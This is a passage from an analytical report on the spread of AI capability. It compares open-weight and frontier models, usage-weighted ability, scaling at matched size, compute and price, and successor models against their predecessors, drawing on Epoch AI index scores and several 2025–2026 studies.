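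| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 150.3 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 6.4 |

The median wait is about seven months. Three open models account for all six waits, so the figures are not independent. The shortest wait depends on a lead of only 0.14 points. The last two waits would be about two weeks shorter if GLM-5.1 counted as open, but Epoch AI's table doesn't show whether it is.

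Measured in points, the gap between the best open-weight model and the record grew during this period. It was 2.7 points at the end of July 2025, 8.6 at the end of that year and 10.5 in mid-June 2026. By then, no open-weight model had matched the record Gemini 3 Pro set in November 2025. But the gap changes abruptly with each major release. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, would reduce the gap to 5.2 points if one counts the model as open like its predecessors.

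A steady seven-month lag is good news for anyone who wants near-frontier ability without depending on a leading company. It doesn't show that the typical open-weight model keeps up, because the lag is also measured between two record-holding models.

### Which models people use

The median release gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as one with millions of users. Weighting models by use gives a better idea of the ability actually available to people. Few companies publish usage figures, so the OpenRouter study is unusually valuable. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Most of their results cover November 2024 to November 2025.

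Reasoning models' share of the tokens processed on this service rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the period. By then, such models had been setting benchmark records for about a year. The share counts all the tokens these models read and wrote, not only their reasoning steps.

But the most popular models were not the record-setting ones. Among reasoning models, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 handled the most tokens, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Grok 4 Fast and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b were also in the leading group. Epoch AI's table has no score for Grok Code Fast 1, but the latest versions of the other four scored between 140.7 and 145.8. They were 4.5 to 9.6 points behind the record of 150.3, which stood until the middle of November 2025, and close to the median of 145.0 for models released in that half-year.

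Other users were much further behind. Meta's models processed 3.96 trillion tokens over the year, about 12% of the total for the ten largest developers of open-weight models. The best of them, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.0, below the record at the start of the period. The study also found that some early users stay with a model far longer than those who come later, and people who keep using an older model don't benefit from a new record until they switch.

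The results for small models are ambiguous. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share on OpenRouter to medium and large ones, which suggests that users were moving to more capable models. But small models are the easiest to run on one's own computer, where OpenRouter cannot measure their use. As Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge, total use of small models may have grown even while their OpenRouter share fell.

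Counting tokens gives programmers a lot of weight. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half, and its requests often contain over 20,000 tokens of input. One such request counts as much as 20 questions of 1,000 tokens each. The rise of reasoning models may therefore reflect a boom in programming more than a change in what most people use. It also doesn't show that existing users switched, since newcomers could have raised the share by starting with reasoning models. Following the same accounts from month to month would distinguish these explanations.

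OpenRouter's users probably adopt new models faster than the general public, so the study's description of OpenRouter as a representative view of how people use AI seems too strong. OpenRouter's customers choose a model for each request from a list of hundreds and can easily change to a better one, while someone who opens a chatbot app will often take whatever model it offers. The typical person may well have been further behind the record than these figures suggest.

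A higher score may also mean little to some users. More than half of the tokens that open-weight models processed were for roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters. The ECI combines benchmarks whose answers can be marked, and a model could improve greatly on those without getting better at telling stories.

### A flagship and its lighter version

The choice of version can matter as much as a year of progress. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant twelve days later. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant at 143.6. That 15.1-point difference equals about 13 months of progress at the rate the record score has recently risen, and the 90% intervals are more than 10 points apart. GPT-5.5 Instant also scored below GPT-5.4 Nano (146.3), a small model released in March. Someone who read about GPT-5.5's results and then used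 the Instant version would have been using a model roughly at the level of the March 2025 frontier.

This gap is large for OpenAI. The three versions of GPT-5.6 that it released together in July 2026, Sol, Terra and Luna, scored 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2, a range of only 4.9 points.

Gaps between model versions can also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. GPT-5 mini scored 142.0 in an earlier edition, 8 points below GPT-5, but 145.9 in the September 2026 edition, which halved the gap. Small differences can still matter in practice. GPT-5 nano was about 3 points below GPT-5 mini in the earlier edition, and Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 nano solved 8% of a set of very difficult mathematics problems, compared with 19% for GPT-5 mini.

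The typical user's model can change without any new release if people shift their use between versions. Suppose four-fifths of conversations go to GPT-5.5 Instant and one-fifth to GPT-5.5. The average score, weighted by use, is 146.6, and the median is 143.6. If GPT-5.5's share doubles to two-fifths, the average rises to 149.6 but the median stays the same. Once its share passes half, the median jumps 15 points to 158.7. A study of use should therefore report the average and several quantiles as well as the median, because a small shift in use near the halfway mark can look like a sudden leap in ability.

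## Comparisons at equal size, compute and price

The median of all releases moves whenever the mix of releases changes, as it did when small models dropped out of Epoch AI's table. Comparing only models of the same size, price or training compute removes most of this problem. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

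Suppose small models score 40 on average one year and 60 the next, while large models go from 60 to 80. If small models make up 20% of releases in the first year and 80% in the second, the average of all releases only goes from 56 to 64, although both kinds gained 20 points. An exact formula separates the improvement from the change in the mix:

change in the average = Σ w × (change in m) + Σ m × (change in w)

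Here m is the average score of a size class and w is its share of releases. The first sum uses the mean of w over the two years, and the second uses the mean of m. In the example, improvement within size classes raised the overall average by 20 points, but the growing share of small models lowered it by 12, leaving a gain of 8. A matched comparison includes only the first sum.

Matching models by size, compute or price can't correct for an evaluator who picks the best models within each class. If most developers move to larger models, the typical release gets better, but a comparison at equal size won't show that improvement. Comparisons at equal size matter most to someone whose computer can only hold models up to a certain size, those at equal price to a paying customer, and those at equal training compute to a forecaster who wants to separate better methods from bigger budgets.

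### Models with about 30 billion parameters

The table below shows scores for four open-weight models of similar size. The last column is calculated from the same scores and compares each model with the record score when that model was released.

| Model | Released | ECI score | 90% interval | Points behind the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | February 2023 | 106.9 | 98.4–111.7 | 19.3 (GPT-4, 18 days later) |
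| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | 116.4–124.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | 124.5–133.1 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | 139.1–144.2 | 16.2 |

The score rose by 35.5 points in about three years, slightly more than the record's 32.4-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 Pro. The rise is still 27 points when measured between the nearest ends of the first and last intervals. Roughly this much progress was therefore possible without record-setting models getting any larger.

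The last column is less reassuring, because the 30-billion-parameter class caught up while the record barely rose after GPT-4, and has been falling behind since. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, the record rose by 28.6 points and the class by 20.0, so the gap widened by 8.6 points, about 30% of the record's rise.

Four hand-picked models are weak evidence, though, because the result depends on which models are chosen. Yi-34B and DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming specialist of nearly the same size, both came out on 2 November 2023, but Yi-34B scored 117.0 and DeepSeek Coder 33B scored 95.6. The rise to Gemma 4 is 25.4 points if the series starts with Yi-34B, and 42.4 points if it starts with MPT-30B, released in June 2023.

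A safer comparison uses every model in the table whose name gives a size between 27 and 35 billion parameters. The median score rises 39.3 points, from 104.6 for the five models from 2023 to 144.0 for the three from 2026. The weakest of the 2026 models scores 25 points higher than the strongest of the 2023 models. Two of the three newer models activate only about 3 billion of their 35 billion parameters at a time, so they should also take less compute to run than the older models.

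Equal size doesn't mean equal training compute. A common approximation is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens takes ten times as much compute as training it on 1.4 trillion. Newer models may also reason at length before answering, which uses more compute for each answer, and developers train some of them on the answers of much larger models. The series shows that a computer with a given amount of memory can now run a far better model, but not how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute.

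### The best open models at each level of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, held training compute fixed instead. They used about 5,000 results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a website that tested open-weight models until March 2025, and tested another 2,400 models themselves. The models took six benchmarks:

- IFEval, on following instructions
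- BBH, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks
- MATH Level 5, on competition mathematics
- GPQA, on graduate-level science
- MuSR, on reasoning in several steps
- MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU

Many of the models are variants of the same base model, which different people trained further. This further training, called post-training, uses little compute compared with the original training but can change scores a lot. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked how well the best variants do at each level of original training compute.

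The researchers estimated the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute fall below, rather than drawing a line through the highest scores. They found unusual scores in every model family, and a single one can determine the maximum. Unlike a quantile, the maximum also tends to rise as people upload more variants.

The quantile follows an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

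Here z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, and y₀ + L is the highest. To find the curve, the researchers minimised a quantity called the pinball loss. If u is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the loss is:

- 0.98 × u for a model above the curve
- 0.02 × |u| for a model below it

A model 10 points above the curve therefore adds 9.8 to the total, and a model 10 points below adds only 0.2. Raising the curve slightly reduces the total by 0.98 per point for each model above it and increases the total by 0.02 per point for each model below. The two effects balance when 2 models in 100 are above the curve, which makes it the 0.98 quantile. Zhang and colleagues used a version with the corner at zero slightly rounded, which is easier for a computer to minimise.

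To see whether the curves changed, they divided the leaderboard into four periods, one up to June 2024 and the three quarters after it. They drew a curve for each period and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, that share was always within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

This result counts how many models beat the old curve, not by how much, so it does not mean that attainable scores changed by less than 2%. If 96% of models are below the curve, 4% are above it, which is twice the intended 2%. In the other direction, the error can never exceed 2 points, because no more than 100% of models can be below a curve. A poor fit can also have a small error on this check. Across all six benchmarks, a flat line that ignored compute missed the target by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

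The newly tested models are better evidence because some date from as late as March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. The best of them still scored below the old curves on most benchmarks, with the main exceptions in mathematics.

If the curve is stable, developers of open models have to use more compute to score higher on one of these benchmarks. If only a few can afford to, the record rises and the typical model stays where it was, but if nearly all of them do, the whole distribution moves up. The curve is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them also requires knowing how compute is spreading among developers.

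In mathematics, scores rose at a given level of training compute, so new records came partly from getting more out of the same compute, which others could in principle copy without a larger budget. But on MATH Level 5, Zhang and colleagues found that this improvement was mainly at high compute, with little sign of it at low compute. The gains in mathematics therefore widened the gap in scores between models with large and small training budgets.

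A separate calculation in the same study seems to contradict the stable curves. At a fixed size of 13 billion parameters, the 0.98 quantile rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the data. This is probably because newer small models are trained on far more text. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens uses about 8 × 10²² FLOPs, and one trained on 13 trillion uses about 10²⁴. The MMLU-Pro curve gives 56% at 10²⁴ FLOPs, close to the 52% for recent 13-billion-parameter models, so these models could have moved along a fixed curve. A fixed curve does not explain the rise on MATH Level 5, because the curve for all periods together gives only 54% at 10²⁴ FLOPs, far below 94%.

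At fixed size, the best small models improved a lot, and the best large models improved more. On a log-odds scale, larger models' advantage grew from nothing to a substantial amount on MMLU-Pro and roughly tripled in mathematics.

All these figures describe the top 2% of models at each level. The same method could estimate the median, with 0.5 in place of 0.98, and that would answer the question of shift or spread much more directly.

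### What the average model gets from its compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closer to the typical model, because they estimated average scores. Their data cover 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, nearly all from the same leaderboard. They fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

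Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which takes a model from 50% to 69%. The period term measures how much all developers gained over time at equal compute, and the developer term measures how far one company's models are above or below others. The remainder is specific to each model.

Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The term for the latest period is 0.69, so a model from late 2022 or early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score. The term was already 0.70 in the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024. All of the measured gain had occurred by then, and average scores at equal compute did not rise further in the following nine months.

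That agrees with Zhang and colleagues, whose curve for MMLU-Pro hardly moved over the same months. At equal compute, neither the average open model nor the best ones made much progress on this benchmark from mid-2024 to early 2025. The two studies share most of their data, so their agreement adds little evidence.

For record-setting models, Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the change of developer +0.3, while the remainder was −1.3. (These add up to 2.6 because of rounding.) The extra compute alone could therefore explain the whole rise, and GPT-4.5 scored lower than its large amount of compute would predict.

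The comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 70B and is 12.6 points ahead of it on the ECI, so the real frontier started from a higher score and presumably from much more compute. The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate that OpenAI has not confirmed. If it is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1.

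Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, ending with DeepSeek-V3 at 73.2%. Compute was again the largest contribution, at +1.5. But the published contributions add up to 1.2, while the starting and ending scores imply a rise of 1.8, so the exact split is unreliable. Both versions exclude reasoning models. When the researchers included ten of them, compute became less important at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

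Methods mattered more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to the fall. The 50-fold figure overstates the fall because Nvidia made Minitron by trimming down a larger model, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to train that model.

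### Do leading companies have better methods?

If a few companies had private methods that got much more out of the same compute, they could widen their lead over other developers without outspending them. Differences between developers explain about 14% of the variation in scores in the full sample. Compared with small developers' models, DeepSeek's score as if they had 2.3 times as much compute, and Microsoft's as if they had 60 times as much.

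The companies with the largest estimated advantage, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no record-setting model in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI's estimated advantage is roughly tenfold, but the margin of error is so wide that there may be no advantage at all. The margins for Anthropic and xAI are also too wide to rule that out. On this evidence, private methods mostly help companies make good small models. They may also have helped the leaders, but the sample contains too few of the leaders' models to tell.

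Models from one company differ from each other almost as much as the companies do. After accounting for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, and 186 times as much on MATH Level 5. These unexplained differences account for nearly half of the variation in the full sample, while compute accounts for 32%. A developer with ordinary methods and a lucky or well-chosen recipe can therefore beat a rival with much more compute. But compute varies even more, with a model at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

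### Practising for the test

A higher score at equal compute can also mean that developers have prepared their models for the kind of question on the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared older and newer models on MMLU. The newer models scored higher at equal training compute, but after the researchers adjusted for this preparation, old and new models followed the same curve of score against compute.

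Training a model for a type of question is different from showing it the answers in advance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider such training malpractice, since a developer who knows that customers will ask multiple-choice questions has good reason to prepare a model for them. But it makes comparisons between models unfair. One way to correct for this is to give every model the same practice on the task before testing it.

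Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues posted the first version of their study in July 2024, before reasoning models appeared, so it doesn't cover later progress. It does cast doubt on the shared progress in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, all of which occurred by June 2024. Mertens and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a close relative of MMLU, so the gains they attribute to better algorithms, equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute, could partly come from more practice with this kind of question. Giving the 809 models the same practice and repeating the regression would test this.

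The adjustment also changed the size at which models started to improve on MMLU. Accuracy had seemed to rise sharply only above a certain size, but after the adjustment it started to rise at a much smaller one. Some small models that seem to do no better than guessing may therefore be more capable than their scores indicate, and a benchmark that is new to them will exaggerate how far they are behind the leading models.

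Zhang and colleagues checked frontier models for a related problem. Developers might have trained on questions from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after they became public. If so, models released later should have scored higher on AIME 2025 than their scores on an older set of mathematics problems would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones scored slightly higher than predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). This test can't detect training that raises both scores equally.

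### Improvements that need scale

So far, this report has treated better methods as a single multiplier, as if they helped everyone equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using experiments instead of a regression. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms from 2012 would need 22,000 times as much compute as those from 2023 to get the same result.

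The researchers trained small models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much extra compute each model then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold reduction, but all the components together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction. After adding other innovations from the literature, the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100-fold for small models, far short of 22,000-fold.

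Much of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder level. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a laboratory with a large budget gained more from it than one with a small budget.

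The other change that depended on scale was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The two changes together contributed a factor of about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

When an invention helps large laboratories more than small ones, the spread can widen even if every developer reads the same papers. An invention that yields a gain of a factor of 8 for a small laboratory and several hundred for a large one raises the record score much more than the typical score. For the same reason, one can't measure progress on models of one size and apply the result to models of another.

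The extrapolation is the weak point because it requires the trend to continue unchanged over many orders of magnitude of compute. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as models in the 30-billion class.

Mertens and colleagues' data on released models could have shown the same effect. If recent inventions helped large models more, an extra unit of log compute should have become more valuable over time. Their estimate of that value rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the increase has a standard error of 0.19, so the true change could be anything from a slight fall to a near doubling. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The switch to the Transformer was over before the Mertens data begin, and when Gundlach and colleagues compared early Transformers with modern ones, they found that the gains had almost no dependence on scale.

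Mathematics may be a newer example, since Zhang and colleagues' curve for it rose mainly at high compute. Post-training seems to matter there, because models without it were far below the curve in mathematics but already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro. If the new post-training methods work well only on models that are already strong, they would raise the top more than the middle, as the Transformer did. Neither study tested this directly.

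### Holding the price fixed

Customers care little about training compute because they pay for answers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running various models on a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by its price per token at the time. The prices date from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast scores rose, first ignoring cost and then holding it fixed.

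| Benchmark | Models | Data points | Yearly rise in log-odds | Same, at fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Best value | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record-setting | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | Best value | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | All | 109 | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Best value | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
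| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | All | 21 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The "best value" group leaves out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. In this group, progress on GPQA Diamond is about half as fast when cost is held fixed. A model that scores 50% would be followed a year later by one that scores 79% with no limit on cost, but only 66% at the same cost. Among all models, progress at fixed cost is about 60% as fast. The slowdown is smaller in mathematics and coding. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved these skills without making the models more expensive to run. The coding results come from only 21 data points and are very uncertain.

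The row for record-setting models is the only one where controlling for cost makes no difference, although one would expect higher spending to matter most there. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The row has only seven data points, too few to separate the effects of time and cost. The finding that half of the progress on GPQA Diamond is associated with higher spending therefore applies to the broader groups and is not yet established for record-setting models.

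A customer with a fixed budget may not have to wait long for performance that once required a larger one. On the mathematics benchmark, a budget of $0.10 bought about the same performance as $1.00 had three months earlier.

For the best-value models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond and 12 in mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, it fell much faster for high scores, by a factor of 31 a year in the top range and only 1.7 in the lowest. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and from competition, which pushes down profit margins. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell, and divided out the improvement in hardware. This left a factor of about 3 a year.

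But that factor again applies only to the best-value models. For all open-weight models together, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and after the adjustment for hardware there was no measurable improvement (a factor of 0.85, with a 90% interval from 0.43 to 1.70). In mathematics the adjusted factor was 1.9. The best open models therefore improved quickly in value for money, while the average one improved slowly or not at all. The researchers point out that developers have other aims, such as speed or skills that these benchmarks don't test, and that the average model may have improved in those ways.

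The factor of 3 is close to the gain in training efficiency in the data of Mertens and colleagues, which was 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or about 3.4-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also treats agreement between training and running costs as support for its own estimate, in which falling prices get half of the weight. But the agreement may be partly a coincidence. The gain in training efficiency had all arrived by June 2024, whereas the prices were falling from April 2024 to November 2025. Developers can also lower the price of an answer by training a smaller model for longer, which saves no compute in training.

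## Successors compared with their predecessors

Comparing each model with its predecessor in the same product line shows whether that line improved, just as palaeontologists compare descendants with their ancestors. Comparing models of equal size or price doesn't show this, because they often come from different developers.

The test pairs a model with the next release from the same developer in the same tier. A tier is the part of the name that stays the same between generations, such as Opus, Flash or mini. Open models named by size are in the same tier if their sizes differ by less than 20%. A dated update counts as a new release. OpenAI's main line runs from GPT-4 through GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its o-series counts separately. The test leaves out side versions, such as Grok 4 Fast, and models with two successors.

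The rule gives 111 pairs when applied to eleven developers in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. The counts are calculated from that table and are not Epoch AI's own results.

| Developer | Pairs | Rises | Mean step (ECI points) | Pairs with separate 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28 | 24 | 3.8 | 13 |
| Google | 22 | 19 | 4.2 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 16 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Meta | 11 | 9 | 3.9 | 1 |
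| Alibaba | 8 | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 7 | 4.7 | 3 |
| xAI | 6 | 5 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 4 | 4 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Mistral | 3 | 3 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Moonshot | 3 | 3 | 5.6 | 2 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All | 111 | 98 | 4.2 | 41 |

The successor scored higher in 88% of the pairs, compared with 57% in Alroy's fossil mammals. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be about 56 rises on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The observed 98 is eight standard deviations above that. The pairs are not fully independent, because developers learn from each other, but this could hardly explain such a large excess.

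The intervals overlap in 70 pairs (63%), including all 13 in which the successor scored lower. In the other 41 pairs, the successor scored higher. Models with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly, because intervals of equal width only separate when the scores differ by 3.3 standard errors, while a difference of 2.3 is already significant at the same level. The number of overlaps also depends on the edition of the index. GPT-5.2's interval is 3.4 points wide in the September table but 9.1 in another edition from Epoch AI, where it overlaps with GPT-5.1's.

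Other reasonable pairing rules would change a few pairs but not the overall result. Treating Claude 3 Opus as the successor to Claude 2.1 would add a rise of 8.2 points, and treating Claude 3 Haiku as the successor to Claude Instant would add a fall of 3.5. Nineteen of the 111 pairs are updates that kept the same version number. Scores rose in 15 of them, and the average gain across all 19 was 1.8 points. Among the 92 pairs with a new version number, scores rose in 83, and the average change was 4.7 points.

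### Rises away from the frontier

Eleven of the successors set a record for the whole table when they came out. Without them, the successor scores higher in 87 of the remaining 100 pairs, and the mean step is 4.0 points. Across all pairs, the share of rises is similar for the three leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (59 of 67), and the other eight developers (39 of 44).

Cheaper models improved too.

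| Model | Released | ECI score | Points behind the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 117.5 | 9.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 127.4 | 9.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 143.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 126.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 135.8 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 145.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | March 2026 | 149.3 | 9.2 |

Anthropic's Haiku models gained 25 points while staying 7 to 9 points behind the record, which is close to a pure shift. OpenAI's mini models gained 22 points, but their distance from the record fluctuated between 3 and 9 points. Buyers of either line got a much better model with each generation, though not necessarily at the same price.

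### Do stronger lines gain more?

A high share of successors could outscore their predecessors under either a shift in typical systems or a widening spread, so the better test is whether stronger model lines gain more than weaker ones over the same period.

Thirteen model lines had a model in the table by the end of June 2025 and a newer one by 13 August 2026. The newer model scored higher in all thirteen, with gains ranging from 7.2 points for Mistral Medium to 23.5 for OpenAI's main line. A linear regression of gain on starting score has a slope of −0.08, with a standard error of 0.27. Model lines that started 10 points higher therefore gained about 1 point less on average, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

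Measurement error alone could explain this slope. Based on the published intervals, it accounts for about a tenth of the variance in the starting scores, enough to make a true slope of zero appear as about −0.1. Using GPT-4.1 as OpenAI's starting model is debatable, since o3 was stronger at the time, but starting from o3 changes the slope only to −0.09.

This fits a shift better than a widening led by the strongest lines. But with only thirteen lines, the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, so the test can't rule out a substantial advantage for either the strongest or the weakest lines.

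The lines spread out somewhat. The median rose by 18.1 points and the best score by 15.8, but the standard deviation grew from 5.4 to 6.9 points. Mistral Medium and GPT-4.1 mini, for example, began within half a point of each other and finished 7 points apart. Timing explains part of the increase in spread, because the latest Haiku in the table dates from October 2025 and the latest Opus from July 2026.

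Comparing successors with predecessors also misses improvements that come from adding a more powerful tier. Eight of the table's 19 record-setting models have no predecessor under the pairing rule. Claude Fable 5, for instance, scored 4.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released twelve days earlier. A developer could improve every existing line at the same rate and still widen the spread by adding such tiers. In this case the gap had mostly closed by July, when Claude Opus 5 came within a point of Fable 5.

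### When the successor scores lower

The largest of the 13 falls was 4.3 points, between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 3.9 points between November 2023 and January 2024, and xAI's Grok fell from 152.1 to 149.2 between versions 4.20 and 4.3 Beta. Claude 2.1 scored 118.3, down from 119.5 for Claude 2, and Llama 3.1-8B scored 115.4, down from 116.3 for Llama 3-8B. Since the intervals overlap in every case, some of these models may not be worse than their predecessors.

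A small sample can easily show a decline that isn't real. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tests how models respond to people who want emotional support. An earlier draft had found Claude Opus 4.7 much worse than Opus 4.6 at holding back advice, with a drop of 0.63, but that comparison used only four shared scenarios. On 30 matched scenarios, Opus 4.7 was better by 0.30 and had improved on all nine qualities tested. GPT-5's sharp decline on the same quality did hold up, but it didn't show in its overall score.

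Even a clearly better successor usually gets some questions wrong that its predecessor got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these cases negative flips. For example, if an old model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a new one answers 70, the new one may have gained 15 correct answers and lost 5.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such losses when models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with version 3.5 lost 4.8% of correct judgements with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A user with a narrow task can therefore be worse off after an upgrade that raises the ECI score.

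Developers may also accept a small gain in capability, or none, for a cheaper model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Neon was only slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon but cost about 17% less per task.

### The successors nobody sees

This test is biased mainly because developers choose what to release. If a new version scores worse than the current one, a developer can keep training it or abandon it, and the worse version never enters the table.

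This filter could produce most of the observed pattern by itself. Suppose a developer's attempts are equally likely to score above or below its current model, and the differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. If the developer releases only the attempts that score higher, every successor beats its predecessor, and the average gain is 4.2 points, the same as in the table. The 88% success rate therefore does not show that 88% of development projects succeed.

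Whether this undermines the test depends on the question. If the question is whether released models improve, the filter is part of the mechanism, because it pushes every line upward. The released model is better than its predecessor, and the next attempt starts from it. Natural selection likewise produces a directed trend from undirected variation. If every developer used such a filter, it would produce a driven trend, and it would produce a shift if the steps were of similar size in all lines.

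The filter makes the share of rises a seriously biased measure of how hard it is to make a better model. If attempts began to fail more often, the time between releases could grow while the share of rises stayed at 88%, and counting pairs would not reveal the slowdown. Google's Flash line, for example, had three new releases in the table between May and August 2026, while its Pro line had none after February. The Pro line still counts as a success in the table because its last release beat the one before.

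A developer may also choose the version that happened to do best on the benchmarks, which exaggerates the gain. Epoch AI says developers' own results may be cherry-picked, and it reduces the problem by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, so the measured gains between successive open-weight models may be the most inflated.

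### Family trees of open models

Open-weight models can be compared with successors that went through much less selection before release. Anyone can fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on their own data, and upload the result to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Many people do this as an experiment or for a narrow purpose, without checking whether the new version is better in general.

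*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compares the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its licence, language and task. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would have produced the opposite pattern, so the two models had changed in similar ways.

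Laufer and colleagues also found an order for the 20 most common licences that matches the usual direction of change in 94% of the pairs they compared. Fine-tuned models tended to move towards more permissive licences and towards English. These trends don't show that the models are getting more capable, because licences and language labels don't measure capability.

Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, measured the performance of more than 2,000 models from four family trees on 2,500 questions about science, general knowledge, everyday reasoning, mathematics and programming. The shares in the last column are calculated from the published ranks.

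| Family | Models tested | Average model | Best official version | Best model | Share that beat the official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
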